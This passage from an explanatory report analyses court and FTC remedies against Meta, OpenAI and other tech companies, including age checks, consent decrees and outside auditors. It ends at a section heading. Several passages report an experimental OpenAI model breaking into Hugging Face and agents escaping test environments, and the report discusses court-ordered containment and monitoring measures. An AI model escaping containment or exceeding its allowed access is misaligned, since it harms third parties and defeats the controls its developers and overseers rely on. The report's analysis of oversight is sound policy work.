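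Many of the terms came from Meta. Biedscheid wrote that he was largely adopting the company's own proposals on addictive use and requiring them to stay in place. Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during the case, and it now needs the state's written agreement or the court's permission to weaken them. The order in the Doe case likewise locked an account that OpenAI had already suspended.

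### What the judge refused

| What the state wanted | What it got | The judge's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict age verification | Meta's weaker proposals | Children's privacy law, and the burden on one company |
| Limits on autoplay and infinite scroll | Nothing | Rivals use the same features, and limits might conflict with speech protections |
| Changes to the recommendation algorithms | Nothing | The requests were vague and might conflict with speech protections |
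| An end to encrypted messages that Meta cannot read | A ban on Instagram, where Meta had already dropped them | Few teenagers in the state use Facebook, and encryption protects privacy |
| A child safety monitor | None for now | The state hadn't said what standard the monitor would apply |

The speech protections are the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued over the design of Meta's products, not users' posts, to avoid Section 230. That was enough to win the nuisance claim, but the speech protections still limited the remedies Biedscheid chose. He was willing to restrict notifications and like counts because they have little to do with content. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations because they determine which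 posts people see, although he had found that they contribute to addictive use.

Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, praised the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit what he can do to protect children online, according to KANW (2026). Section 230 would probably be less of an obstacle in a chatbot case, because the company's own system generates the harmful text, but courts haven't settled that question.

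Critics were disappointed about the features left out. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Huamani and Schuettler that those features are an important cause of problematic use. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics pointed out that the evidence against any one feature will look weaker than the evidence against all of them together. A judge who reviews a product feature by feature could therefore find each one too minor to justify an order.

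### Age checks and children's privacy law

Almost everything in the order depends on Meta knowing who is a child. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but found that he couldn't order much of it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars online services from knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13 without telling the parents and getting their consent. The rules under the act count passive tracking as collection. To find out whether a user is 12, Meta would often have to collect data that it may not collect from a 12-year-old without a parent's consent.

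Early in 2026 the FTC, which enforces the act, announced that in certain cases it would not pursue services that collect data only to check someone's age. Biedscheid didn't think he could rely on this policy. It gives companies no legal rights, and the agency can change it, so Meta might obey the court and later face a federal action for doing so.

Older teenagers' ages are easier to verify, because many have a driver's license or a record of purchases. For younger users, the judge accepted Meta's proposals, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must try to build a model within two years that predicts which users are under 13. It must also ask users its systems already classify as under 13 to prove their age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't do so within 30 days. That second requirement seems to conflict with the judge's conclusion that he can't make Meta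 request personal data from children, but it is probably allowed because Meta offered to do it.

Meta had also warned the court that it would have to pull its services out of New Mexico if ordered to verify ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). Torrez answered that the company was refusing to put children first. Biedscheid wrote that imposing heavy sign-up checks on Meta alone could amount to closing the factory. He thought app stores and phone companies could help establish users' ages, but he couldn't give them orders because they weren't parties to the case. He also noted that Britain, the European Union and Australia had acted through their legislatures.

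### When an order binds one company

A court can restrict only the companies in the case. Suppose a limit on Instagram makes a teenager spend 40 fewer hours a month there, and 30 of those hours go to TikTok instead. If the two apps are equally harmful, the limit spares her only 10 hours of harmful use, while Meta loses 40 hours of usage. The more easily users switch, the less an order against one company protects them, and the more usage that company loses for each hour of protection. Biedscheid gave this as a main reason for not restricting autoplay and infinite scroll.

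He didn't apply the argument evenly, because the 90-hour limit and the notification rules also bind only Meta. The difference is probably one of degree. The limit affects a small group of very heavy users, while removing infinite scroll would make Instagram feel worse than its rivals to every teenager each time they opened it.

Switching chatbots is easy too. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states suing OpenAI, so a safeguard that a court ordered only for ChatGPT would leave more than half of the market unchanged. Few people would switch chatbots because one shows a crisis line, but a teenager who wants a romantic chatbot might well look for another. A plaintiff can sue several developers at once, as the nonprofits did. A company that has already accepted limits may also push for its rivals to accept them, as Meta did after it settled with nearly every state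 in August. A regulator that licenses a whole industry avoids this problem, at least within its own borders.

### What the states want from OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, apparently the first such suit by a state. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state asks the court to stop the practices, end the nuisance and hold Altman personally liable.

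One of Florida's requests is much easier to grant than the others. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants to block OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. COPPA, the federal law that was an obstacle for the New Mexico judge, would support this order because it already forbids much of that collection. Florida later asked for far more in its motion to bar new models without outside oversight.

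The July break-in at Hugging Face added to the complaints against OpenAI. On August 3 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that the company had let loose an experimental model without reasonable controls. Six of those states were among the eight that sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. But their suits are mainly about ChatGPT's users. According to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026), Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, feeds paranoia and coaches people toward suicide or violence, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

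The October suits rest on consumer protection law, and the remedy may depend on whether the states prove deception or unfairness. If a judge finds only that OpenAI deceived people, the company could comply by advertising more honestly and adding warnings, without changing the model. If the judge finds the product itself unfair to consumers, that would support an order to change it. A court could also use nuisance law against ChatGPT's medical advice. In 1940 the New Mexico Supreme Court allowed a suit to stop an untrained man from practicing medicine, because he endangered the health of a whole community. That precedent fits a chatbot better than the sewage cases do, although ChatGPT also gives a lot of useful advice.

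California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case therefore concerns what a company does with its models in testing, before the public can use them.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to the protections for children already in ChatGPT and promising to keep improving them. That response could backfire, because a judge who accepts that the protections work can order OpenAI to keep them, as Biedscheid did with Meta. A spokesperson also said the company wants to work with the states on "pragmatic AI policies" that would reach beyond OpenAI. A judge may take seriously the underlying objection that an injunction would bind only one company.

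### Could a judge order a company to align its models?

Besides safeguards for users, some of the states reportedly want an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A model is aligned if it reliably does what people want, even in situations its developers never tested.

The court's order would first have to match the wrong proven at trial. Evidence that ChatGPT gave a teenager terrible advice supports an order about how it talks to teenagers, but does little to show that OpenAI's research will produce a machine that nobody can control. Under New Mexico's rule, the state would have to show that such an outcome was highly probable. Other states word the test differently, but any judge will want some link between the harm at trial and the activity the order forbids.

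The wording would also be a problem. People disagree about human values, and no accepted test shows that a model has them. No developer can currently "ensure" alignment either, so the condition would work as a ban. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's requests about algorithms, which were modest by comparison, because they were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He turned down the monitor for a similar reason. He explained that an ordinary pollution monitor measures known pollutants against a set limit, whereas the state wanted someone who would also choose the pollutants and set the limits. A monitor for alignment would likewise have to decide what to measure and what limits to apply.

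Enforcement would also be harder. The US Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a court should not hold a party in contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether its conduct was forbidden. Researchers disagree so much about alignment that OpenAI could nearly always find an expert to raise such doubt.

A judge could write a narrower order that regulates procedures. Besides keeping hacking agents off machines connected to the internet, OpenAI might have to:

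- get a named employee's written approval before an AI system starts or changes the training of another model;
- let an outside evaluator run a fixed set of tests before the company uses a new model internally;
- keep complete logs of what its agents do, and report any escape to the state within 48 hours.

A monitor could check all of these, and a breach would be clear enough to punish. Passing the tests would not show that a model is aligned, since it may still behave badly later. The tests would also go out of date unless somebody kept asking the judge to revise them. Terms like these would fit California's case much better than they would fit the consumer protection suits. If the state proves that OpenAI's poor containment led to the July break-in, a judge can order better containment without deciding what human values are.

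## What have FTC settlements made technology companies do?

The FTC sets long-term rules for individual technology companies, usually through settlements. Google, Twitter and Facebook all accepted 20-year orders in 2011 and 2012, and all three later paid penalties for breaking them. In 2023 the agency proposed to stop Facebook's owner, Meta, from launching anything new until an outside assessor had approved its privacy program. This would have been close to a licensing requirement, but the proposal has been in litigation since. The FTC has also made companies delete AI models and stop using an AI system. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

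### How a settlement becomes an order

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If Finch advertised its companion chatbot as safe for teenagers without testing how it handles messages about self-harm, the FTC would have a fairly easy deception case. If Finch made no safety claims, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, and Finch would point to the teenagers who enjoyed the chatbot and came to no harm.

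After investigating, the agency typically shows the company a draft complaint and proposes an order to settle it. Most companies sign without admitting anything. The public gets 30 days to comment before the commissioners make the order final. Orders that the agency issues itself normally last 20 years.

A first breach of Section 5 usually carries no fine, though some laws, such as the children's privacy act COPPA, have their own penalties. Once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, the figure the FTC set in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. If a company misled 100,000 users in breach of its order and the judge counted each user as a violation, the maximum would be about $5.3 billion. Judges weigh the harm, the company's good faith and its ability to pay, so actual penalties are usually far below the maximum.

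Some FTC settlements become court orders, and breaching one is contempt of court. In 2015 the payment processor Cardflex accepted a court order limiting the kinds of businesses it could serve. The FTC accused it of contempt in December 2025, and five months later the judge agreed and ordered $6.5 million in compensation, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

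### Two rulings that limit the agency

An employee at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data security program, and LabMD went to court instead of settling.

In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's lax data security was unfair but still threw out the FTC's order, which required a reasonable security program. The judges reasoned that at a later contempt hearing, the FTC's expert could testify that a reasonable program would include a particular safeguard, LabMD's expert could disagree, and nothing in the order would settle the dispute. The judge would end up designing the program, one hearing at a time. An FTC order therefore has to be as specific as an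 injunction.

The ruling doesn't cancel orders that companies have already accepted, since a company that settles gives up its right to challenge the terms. But it showed the FTC that a vague settlement might be unenforceable. The agency responded by writing more detailed orders, which might require encryption, yearly staff training or limits on who can see stored data. An order that only required an AI company to have a "reasonable" safety program would face the same objection as LabMD's. But an order that lists today's safeguards may omit the ones that matter in ten years.

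In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in federal court, does not allow courts to order refunds. A lower court had relied on that section to order payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay about $1.27 billion. The FTC can still win injunctions under Section 13(b). It can also still win refunds when a company breaks one of its rules, or after a slower process that begins with a case inside the agency. A first case against an AI developer would therefore most likely end in a list of conditions, with little or no money owed.

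### Google and Twitter break their orders

In 2011 Google settled charges over Buzz, a social network that had revealed whom Gmail users emailed most. It promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to run a privacy program that an outside assessor would check every two years. In August 2012 it paid $22.5 million for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser with advertising cookies after telling them it would not. The penalty was the largest up to that time for violating an FTC order, and equaled about four hours of Google's revenue that year.

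Twitter came under an FTC order in 2011 after hackers took control of accounts, including Barack Obama's. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used that information to target advertisements. In 2022 it paid $150 million and accepted a new order that made it review the privacy risks of new products before launch.

The new order seems to have changed some behavior at Twitter. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, told Congress in February 2024 that soon after buying the company, Elon Musk had directed staff to give outside writers full access to its systems. Longtime security employees, worried about the order, had staff look things up for the writers instead. An order can give employees a reason to refuse their boss that an ordinary company policy doesn't.

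Twitter misused security data for six years while it was under an order about privacy and security. But these cases don't show how often orders fail, because nobody hears about the breaches an order prevents.

### Facebook from 2012 to the $5 billion settlement

According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued in January 2025, the agency's 2012 complaint alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let other companies see it. Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted an order that banned such misstatements and required a privacy program.

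The FTC opened a new investigation in 2018, after news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users through another developer's app. The agency concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. Facebook had promised to stop giving apps the data of their users' friends, but many apps still received it, and Facebook was more lenient with the developers that brought in the most revenue. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, roughly 9% of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it would neither fix the problems nor deter the company.

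The settlement replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one, which took effect in April 2020. Facebook had to:

- review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document how it would reduce them;
- supervise outside apps more closely and punish developers who broke its rules;
- report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users;
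- follow new limits on facial recognition and on the use of phone numbers collected for security;
- have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify every quarter that the company was complying.

Like a license review, the privacy review happens before launch, but Facebook's own staff carry it out, and nobody outside the company has to agree with the result.

In May 2025 NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta, formerly Facebook, planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. But internal documents NPR saw showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI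 safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the part of the company that handled these reviews, according to Business Insider.

Automation may well catch routine problems more consistently than a tired reviewer. It is weaker when the product team doesn't recognize a risk, because the system depends on the team's answers. A team that thinks its chatbot has nothing to do with children will say so on the form. A regulator might ask why the team was so sure, but a company under pressure to launch has less reason to ask.

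### What an FTC assessment tests

Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, examined the outside checks on Google and Facebook in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018). She found that the orders required "assessments", which are weaker than what most people would call an audit. The assessors largely checked whether the companies met goals the companies had written themselves, whereas an auditor would apply a standard set by someone else. The assessors also relied heavily on management's statements.

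Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, examined the two years to February 2017 and reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. PwC had checked the privacy program, which could look fine as written while data was leaking to outside developers.

The 2020 order addressed some of these problems. It barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's word and required the FTC to approve the choice of firm. The FTC says the first assessment under the new terms, which covered the six months to April 2021, found gaps and weaknesses that together posed substantial risks to the public, though the agency has redacted how many. Meta says the agency's findings are inaccurate or incomplete, and the program was still new at the time. Still, the stricter terms produced a critical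 report within about a year, whereas PwC had given Facebook a clean result during the Cambridge Analytica affair. Gray's criticism therefore probably counts more against the older assessments than against outside checks in general.

### The 2023 proposal to stop launches

On May 3, 2023, the FTC used that assessment to propose a much tougher order. It would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. It would also strictly limit Meta's use of data about children and teenagers. Yuan and Swift write in *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening* (2026) that Meta could lose the ability to use minors' data to target advertisements or to train AI.

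The agency relied on Section 5(b) of the FTC Act instead of suing Meta for breaking the 2020 order. Section 5(b) lets it change an order after a hearing if facts or law have changed or if the public interest requires it. The lawyers Burstein, Hutnik and Villafranco (2023), in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, objected that the agency should have taken its claims of a breach to federal court. The objection has some force, because in court the government would have to prove the violations to a judge. Under Section 5(b), the commissioners who proposed the changes would also decide whether to adopt them, and an appeals court would review the decision only afterwards. But if the agency had to win a lawsuit every time an order proved too weak, it would rarely strengthen its orders.

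Most of the dispute since then has been about who controls the 2020 settlement. A five-page court order covered the $5 billion penalty and required Facebook to consent to a new FTC order, and a longer document, Attachment A, set out the privacy terms. In November 2023 Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, held that Attachment A belonged to the FTC alone, so he had no power to stop the agency from changing it.

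The appeals court reversed Kelly on May 16, 2025. Writing for the court in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Randolph (2025) treated the court order as a kind of contract and found its text unclear on whether it included the attachment. He therefore looked at what Kelly had written when approving the deal, which praised the order for spelling out Facebook's obligations and deadlines. Because those appeared only in Attachment A, Randolph concluded that the attachment was part of the court order and that Kelly could hear Meta's objections. The appeals court didn't decide whether the FTC may change the terms.

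Meta asked Kelly again in February 2026 to block the FTC. It argues that an agency can't revise a federal court's final judgment and that the FTC is denying Meta the forum it bargained for (MediaPost, *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government replied in April that Meta had negotiated the deal knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). At a hearing on November 12, Meta's lawyer argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Kelly does not appear to have ruled by early December.

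If Meta wins, the FTC will probably have to persuade a judge that circumstances have changed significantly since 2020, which is harder than deciding for itself that the public interest requires a change. Meta's separate lawsuit, which challenges the process as unconstitutional, has been on hold since June 2025. Meanwhile, Meta has kept launching products. It released the social network Threads two months after the proposal and its Meta AI assistant two months after that, both of which the proposal could have delayed.

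### How close is this to a license?

| | What gets checked | Who checks it | Can an outsider stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 order | The privacy program, every two years | An outside assessor | No |
| 2020 order | Each new or changed product, and the program | Company staff for products, an outside assessor for the program | No |
| 2023 proposal | The program as a whole | An outside assessor | Yes, until the assessor confirms compliance |
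| Typical product license | The product | A regulator | Yes |

The 2023 proposal shares the most important feature of a license, which is that Meta would have to show compliance before it could launch. It would work more like a suspended operating permit than pre-market approval, because once the assessor was satisfied with the program, Meta could again release products that no outsider had examined. The proposal would therefore not stop a dangerous product from a company with good paperwork, and it might delay a harmless interface change while the company fixed an unrelated weakness.

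The assessor acting as gatekeeper would also be a private firm that Meta pays. If it refused to confirm compliance, Meta would lose a great deal of money every week, so the firm would be under intense pressure. A government regulator also faces pressure, but not from its own client. The proposal also covers only privacy at one company.

The FTC reached this point only after a complaint in 2012, a breach, a $5 billion settlement and a critical assessment, and the restriction has still never applied. It can't realistically use orders like this to control the first release of a risky AI system, but it could more plausibly use them to tighten control over a company that has already broken its promises.

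### Deleting models and banning systems

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, although for most users it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company had also kept photos after people deactivated their accounts, and it used some users' pictures to build face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

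Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep what it gained from them, the trained model. The threat of having to delete a model would be serious for a frontier developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it. But a judge or the FTC might hesitate to destroy a model because 0.1% of its training data was obtained improperly, especially if millions of people used it. The remedy also doesn't cover a dangerous model trained on lawful data, and it can't remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

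The Rite Aid settlement is a better precedent for safety conditions. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC charged this as an unfair practice, so its order could set conditions on the system itself.

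The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. After that, the company would have to assess the risks and test for accuracy and bias before deploying face recognition or any similar system that identifies people by their bodies or behavior. It would also have to keep testing during use, tell customers about the system, and shut it down if it couldn't control the risks. These conditions are close to those a regulator might attach to a license, except that Rite Aid would have decided for itself whether it met them.

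No one will find out how well these conditions work, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with about three years of the ban left. The company was already in bankruptcy when it signed the settlement. It had also stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban, like much of the New Mexico order against Meta, required the company to continue what it was already doing.

Most of the FTC's AI cases since then have been about false advertising, and the resulting orders mostly control what a company may claim. In September 2024 the agency announced actions against five companies, called Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff described three of them as old-fashioned business opportunity schemes. Another defendant, DoNotPay, had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which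 had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing found 53%. A case against Air AI, over the marketing of its software and of licenses to resell it, ended in a settlement that a court entered on March 31, 2026, according to the FTC's litigation report.

### Rytr and the power to undo an order

Rytr, the fifth defendant in Operation AI Comply, sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications news site, reports that the FTC under Khan thought the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post large numbers of fake reviews. Some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, but the FTC's case relied on how people would probably use them, without proof that any had deceived a shopper. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature.

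On December 22, 2025, the FTC reopened that order and set it aside. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that the agency, by then under new leadership, decided that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order did not benefit consumers. The reversal was also the first result of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency as objecting to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

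That objection is reasonable for a writing tool, since any word processor can also produce a fake review. It would be much more worrying as a general rule, because the case for safeguards on a frontier model often rests on what criminals could do with the model, and an agency that waited for each misuse to happen would act too late to prevent the worst ones.

The FTC set aside its order against Rytr about a year after making it final, because nobody with a right to object wanted to keep it. It has been trying to tighten its order against Meta for three and a half years. Orders that the agency controls are therefore easier to loosen than to tighten, at least when the company fights back.

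A court order is harder to drop. TikTok settled a children's privacy case with the FTC in 2019, and the government sued it again in 2024. On September 21, 2026, a federal judge rejected a $400 million settlement of the second case that would also have canceled the 2019 deal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). An agency that wants its conditions to survive a change of government has a reason to put them in a court order, but the Meta case shows that it may then lose the power to tighten them on its own.

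### Settlements as a body of law

An order binds only the company that signed it, but lawyers for other companies read it too. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog studied the agency's privacy cases since the late 1990s. Nearly all had ended in settlements, so judges had said very little about them. Companies still treated the complaints and orders as a guide to what the law required, which was reasonable because the agency's approach was fairly consistent. Solove and Hartzog concluded that the settlements worked much like common law, the rules judges build up case by case. They also found that the settlements had moved over time from holding companies to their own promises toward a general standard of good practice.

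If that holds for AI, a few orders could influence the whole industry without any licensing law. Any retailer could learn from the Rite Aid order what the FTC expected of face recognition, and could comply before the agency investigated it. This is the best answer to the objection that each order binds only one company.

A settlement shows only what one company was willing to sign, perhaps to avoid bad publicity, and no judge has tested the legal theory behind it. When a company did go to court, in *LabMD*, the court found a standard clause unenforceable. Rytr's order lost its value as guidance as soon as the commission changed its position. Common law changes too, but judges usually have to explain why they are departing from earlier decisions. Solove and Hartzog's argument is stronger for privacy, where the agency had well over a decade of fairly steady practice, than for AI, where it has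 issued a handful of orders and taken opposite positions on one of them.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long list of questions about false statements and data security, apparently without a public result. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the agency can use what it learns to open cases.

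The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic is more directly about safety. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on September 30, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that had not previously been public. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. The subpoenas went out on October 14 and each runs to more than 50 pages, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). By late October the FTC was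 also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. As of early December, the agency had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case. If a company told customers that it tested its models securely while its agents were escaping from test environments, the FTC could use the same theory it used against Google and Facebook. An unfairness case would change how the companies build and test models more than a deception case would, but the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers. That is harder when the victim is another technology company, as in the Hugging Face break-in, although the FTC can treat businesses as consumers.

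The investigation could take years if the companies resist. The FTC can't punish a company for ignoring a subpoena until a court orders compliance. In its inquiry into the dating app OkCupid, the agency went to court in May 2022 to enforce a demand, and the judge granted part of it in June 2025. The case settled in 2026, according to the FTC's litigation report. By the end of June 2026, the agency had also withdrawn demands to at least five organizations that had sued it on free-speech grounds, including Media Matters and the American Academy of Pediatrics. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a weaker argument against questions about security incidents than those groups had against questions about their advocacy.

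If the companies settle, the FTC could adapt the Rite Aid conditions to frontier models. It could ask the companies to carry out risk assessments and specified tests before using a new model, even internally, and to stop using any model whose risks they can't control. An outside assessor could check the test results as well as the safety program. The companies would probably pay nothing at first, but the order would bind them for up to 20 years, with heavy penalties for breaking it. Facebook was in that position in 2012 and agreed to pay for a breach seven years later.

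## Can an outside monitor tell whether a company is complying?

A monitor can usually tell whether a company is complying if the order sets a test that two people would score the same way and the monitor can see the underlying evidence. PwC, by contrast, checked Facebook against the company's own goals. Since then, Meta has accepted two decrees with numerical limits and an outside checker, one on housing advertisements in 2022 and one on teenagers' use of its apps in August 2026. Both sets of limits apply to machine-learning systems, so the decrees are the closest existing models for monitoring an AI product.

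### Meta's auditor

On August 26, 2026, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. A federal judge entered the consent decree the same day, according to PPC Land. Teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only messages from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent loosens the limits. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, but Texas settled separately. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the possible cost of the two settlements at about $18 billion. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the multistate settlement was weaker than what he had won in court.

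Meta's teen social media settlement provides for an independent auditor, an outside check that the New Mexico judge refused to order. A bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices chooses the auditor together with Meta, and either side can reject a candidate. According to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), the auditor can question Meta's staff, examine its systems, and read raw data and internal messages. Meta can withhold legally privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

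If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The auditor can't fine Meta or switch off a feature, but it can take its concerns directly to the committee, and the states can then ask a court to enforce the decree. Parents get no new right to sue over a breach. Most of Meta's duties last ten years and the auditor serves for five, so from about 2031 the states will have to find breaches without an auditor.

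Critics have focused on who gets to read the results. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, welcomed an independent check on Meta's statements. But he told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. The auditor will publish summaries, according to JURIST, but it might report that the age checks met their targets without giving the results for each age group, which would be of little use to a parent or a researcher. Companies will hand over raw data and internal messages more readily if their rivals can't read them, and teenagers could learn how to beat the age checks from a detailed report, but neither reason justifies withholding pass rates.

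### An error limit for age checks

As in New Mexico, most of the terms depend on Meta knowing its users' ages. Before the deal Meta had released no error rates for its AI age checks, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* pointed out. The settlement limits how often a check may mistake a minor for an adult:

| Type of age check | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
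|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by an outside company | August 2027 | 3% | 10% |
| Built by Meta | August 2027 | 7% | 14% |
| Built by Meta | August 2028 | 5% | 10% |

If Meta checks 100,000 users aged 13 to 15 with a purchased tool, the settlement allows it to wrongly pass up to 3,000 as adults. If it uses its own tool, the limit is 7,000 in the first year. Meta can't get the looser limit by copying a commercial tool, because a copy counts as commercial. One critic interviewed by PBS called this part of the settlement "reasonably good because it has measurement".

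The limits exclude "method circumvention", such as holding an older brother's face up to the camera. Suppose that of those 100,000 younger teenagers, 3,000 get through because the software guesses wrong and another 12,000 get through by cheating. The true failure rate is 15%, but Meta still meets the 3% limit. The settlement separately requires Meta to limit repeated attempts and to recheck adults who behave like teenagers, but it sets no numerical limit on how many teenagers get through by cheating.

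The states' test also sets no limit on how many adults are wrongly classed as minors, so a system that classed everybody as a minor would score a perfect 0%. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that an adult wrongly classed as a teenager gets only a right to appeal. Meta has a strong commercial reason to avoid this mistake, because adults who could use Instagram for only two hours a day would leave. The missing limit therefore probably matters less than it would for a company that gained from excluding people. But a monitor who looked only at the official number couldn't tell whether adults were being misclassified.

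The score also depends on who is in the test. To measure an error rate, a tester needs people whose real ages are known. A 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the accuracy of age-estimation software varied with image quality, sex and country of birth, according to eWeek. Meta could pass a test on clear photographs and do much worse on the blurry ones users send. The privacy group EPIC notes that the settlement requires yearly independent audits and systems that work across demographic groups, which should catch the most obvious cases of this problem.

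Other terms are harder to check. Anyone with access to Meta's logs can see whether the apps let a teenager in at 2 a.m., but the settlement also bans filters that give a face an effect only cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup could achieve, while allowing parody and ordinary smoothing. The states promised to send Meta examples within two months because the definition leaves hard cases open. Meta must also keep "age inappropriate" posts from teenagers, using its own categories. EFF says that Meta has applied its nudity rules inconsistently, including to posts about breast and testicular self-exams, and fears that an attorney general could now press it to hide more such posts. An auditor can count the posts Meta hid, but whether Meta should have hidden them depends on a judgment about what teenagers ought to see.

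### Five billion dollars that depend on rivals

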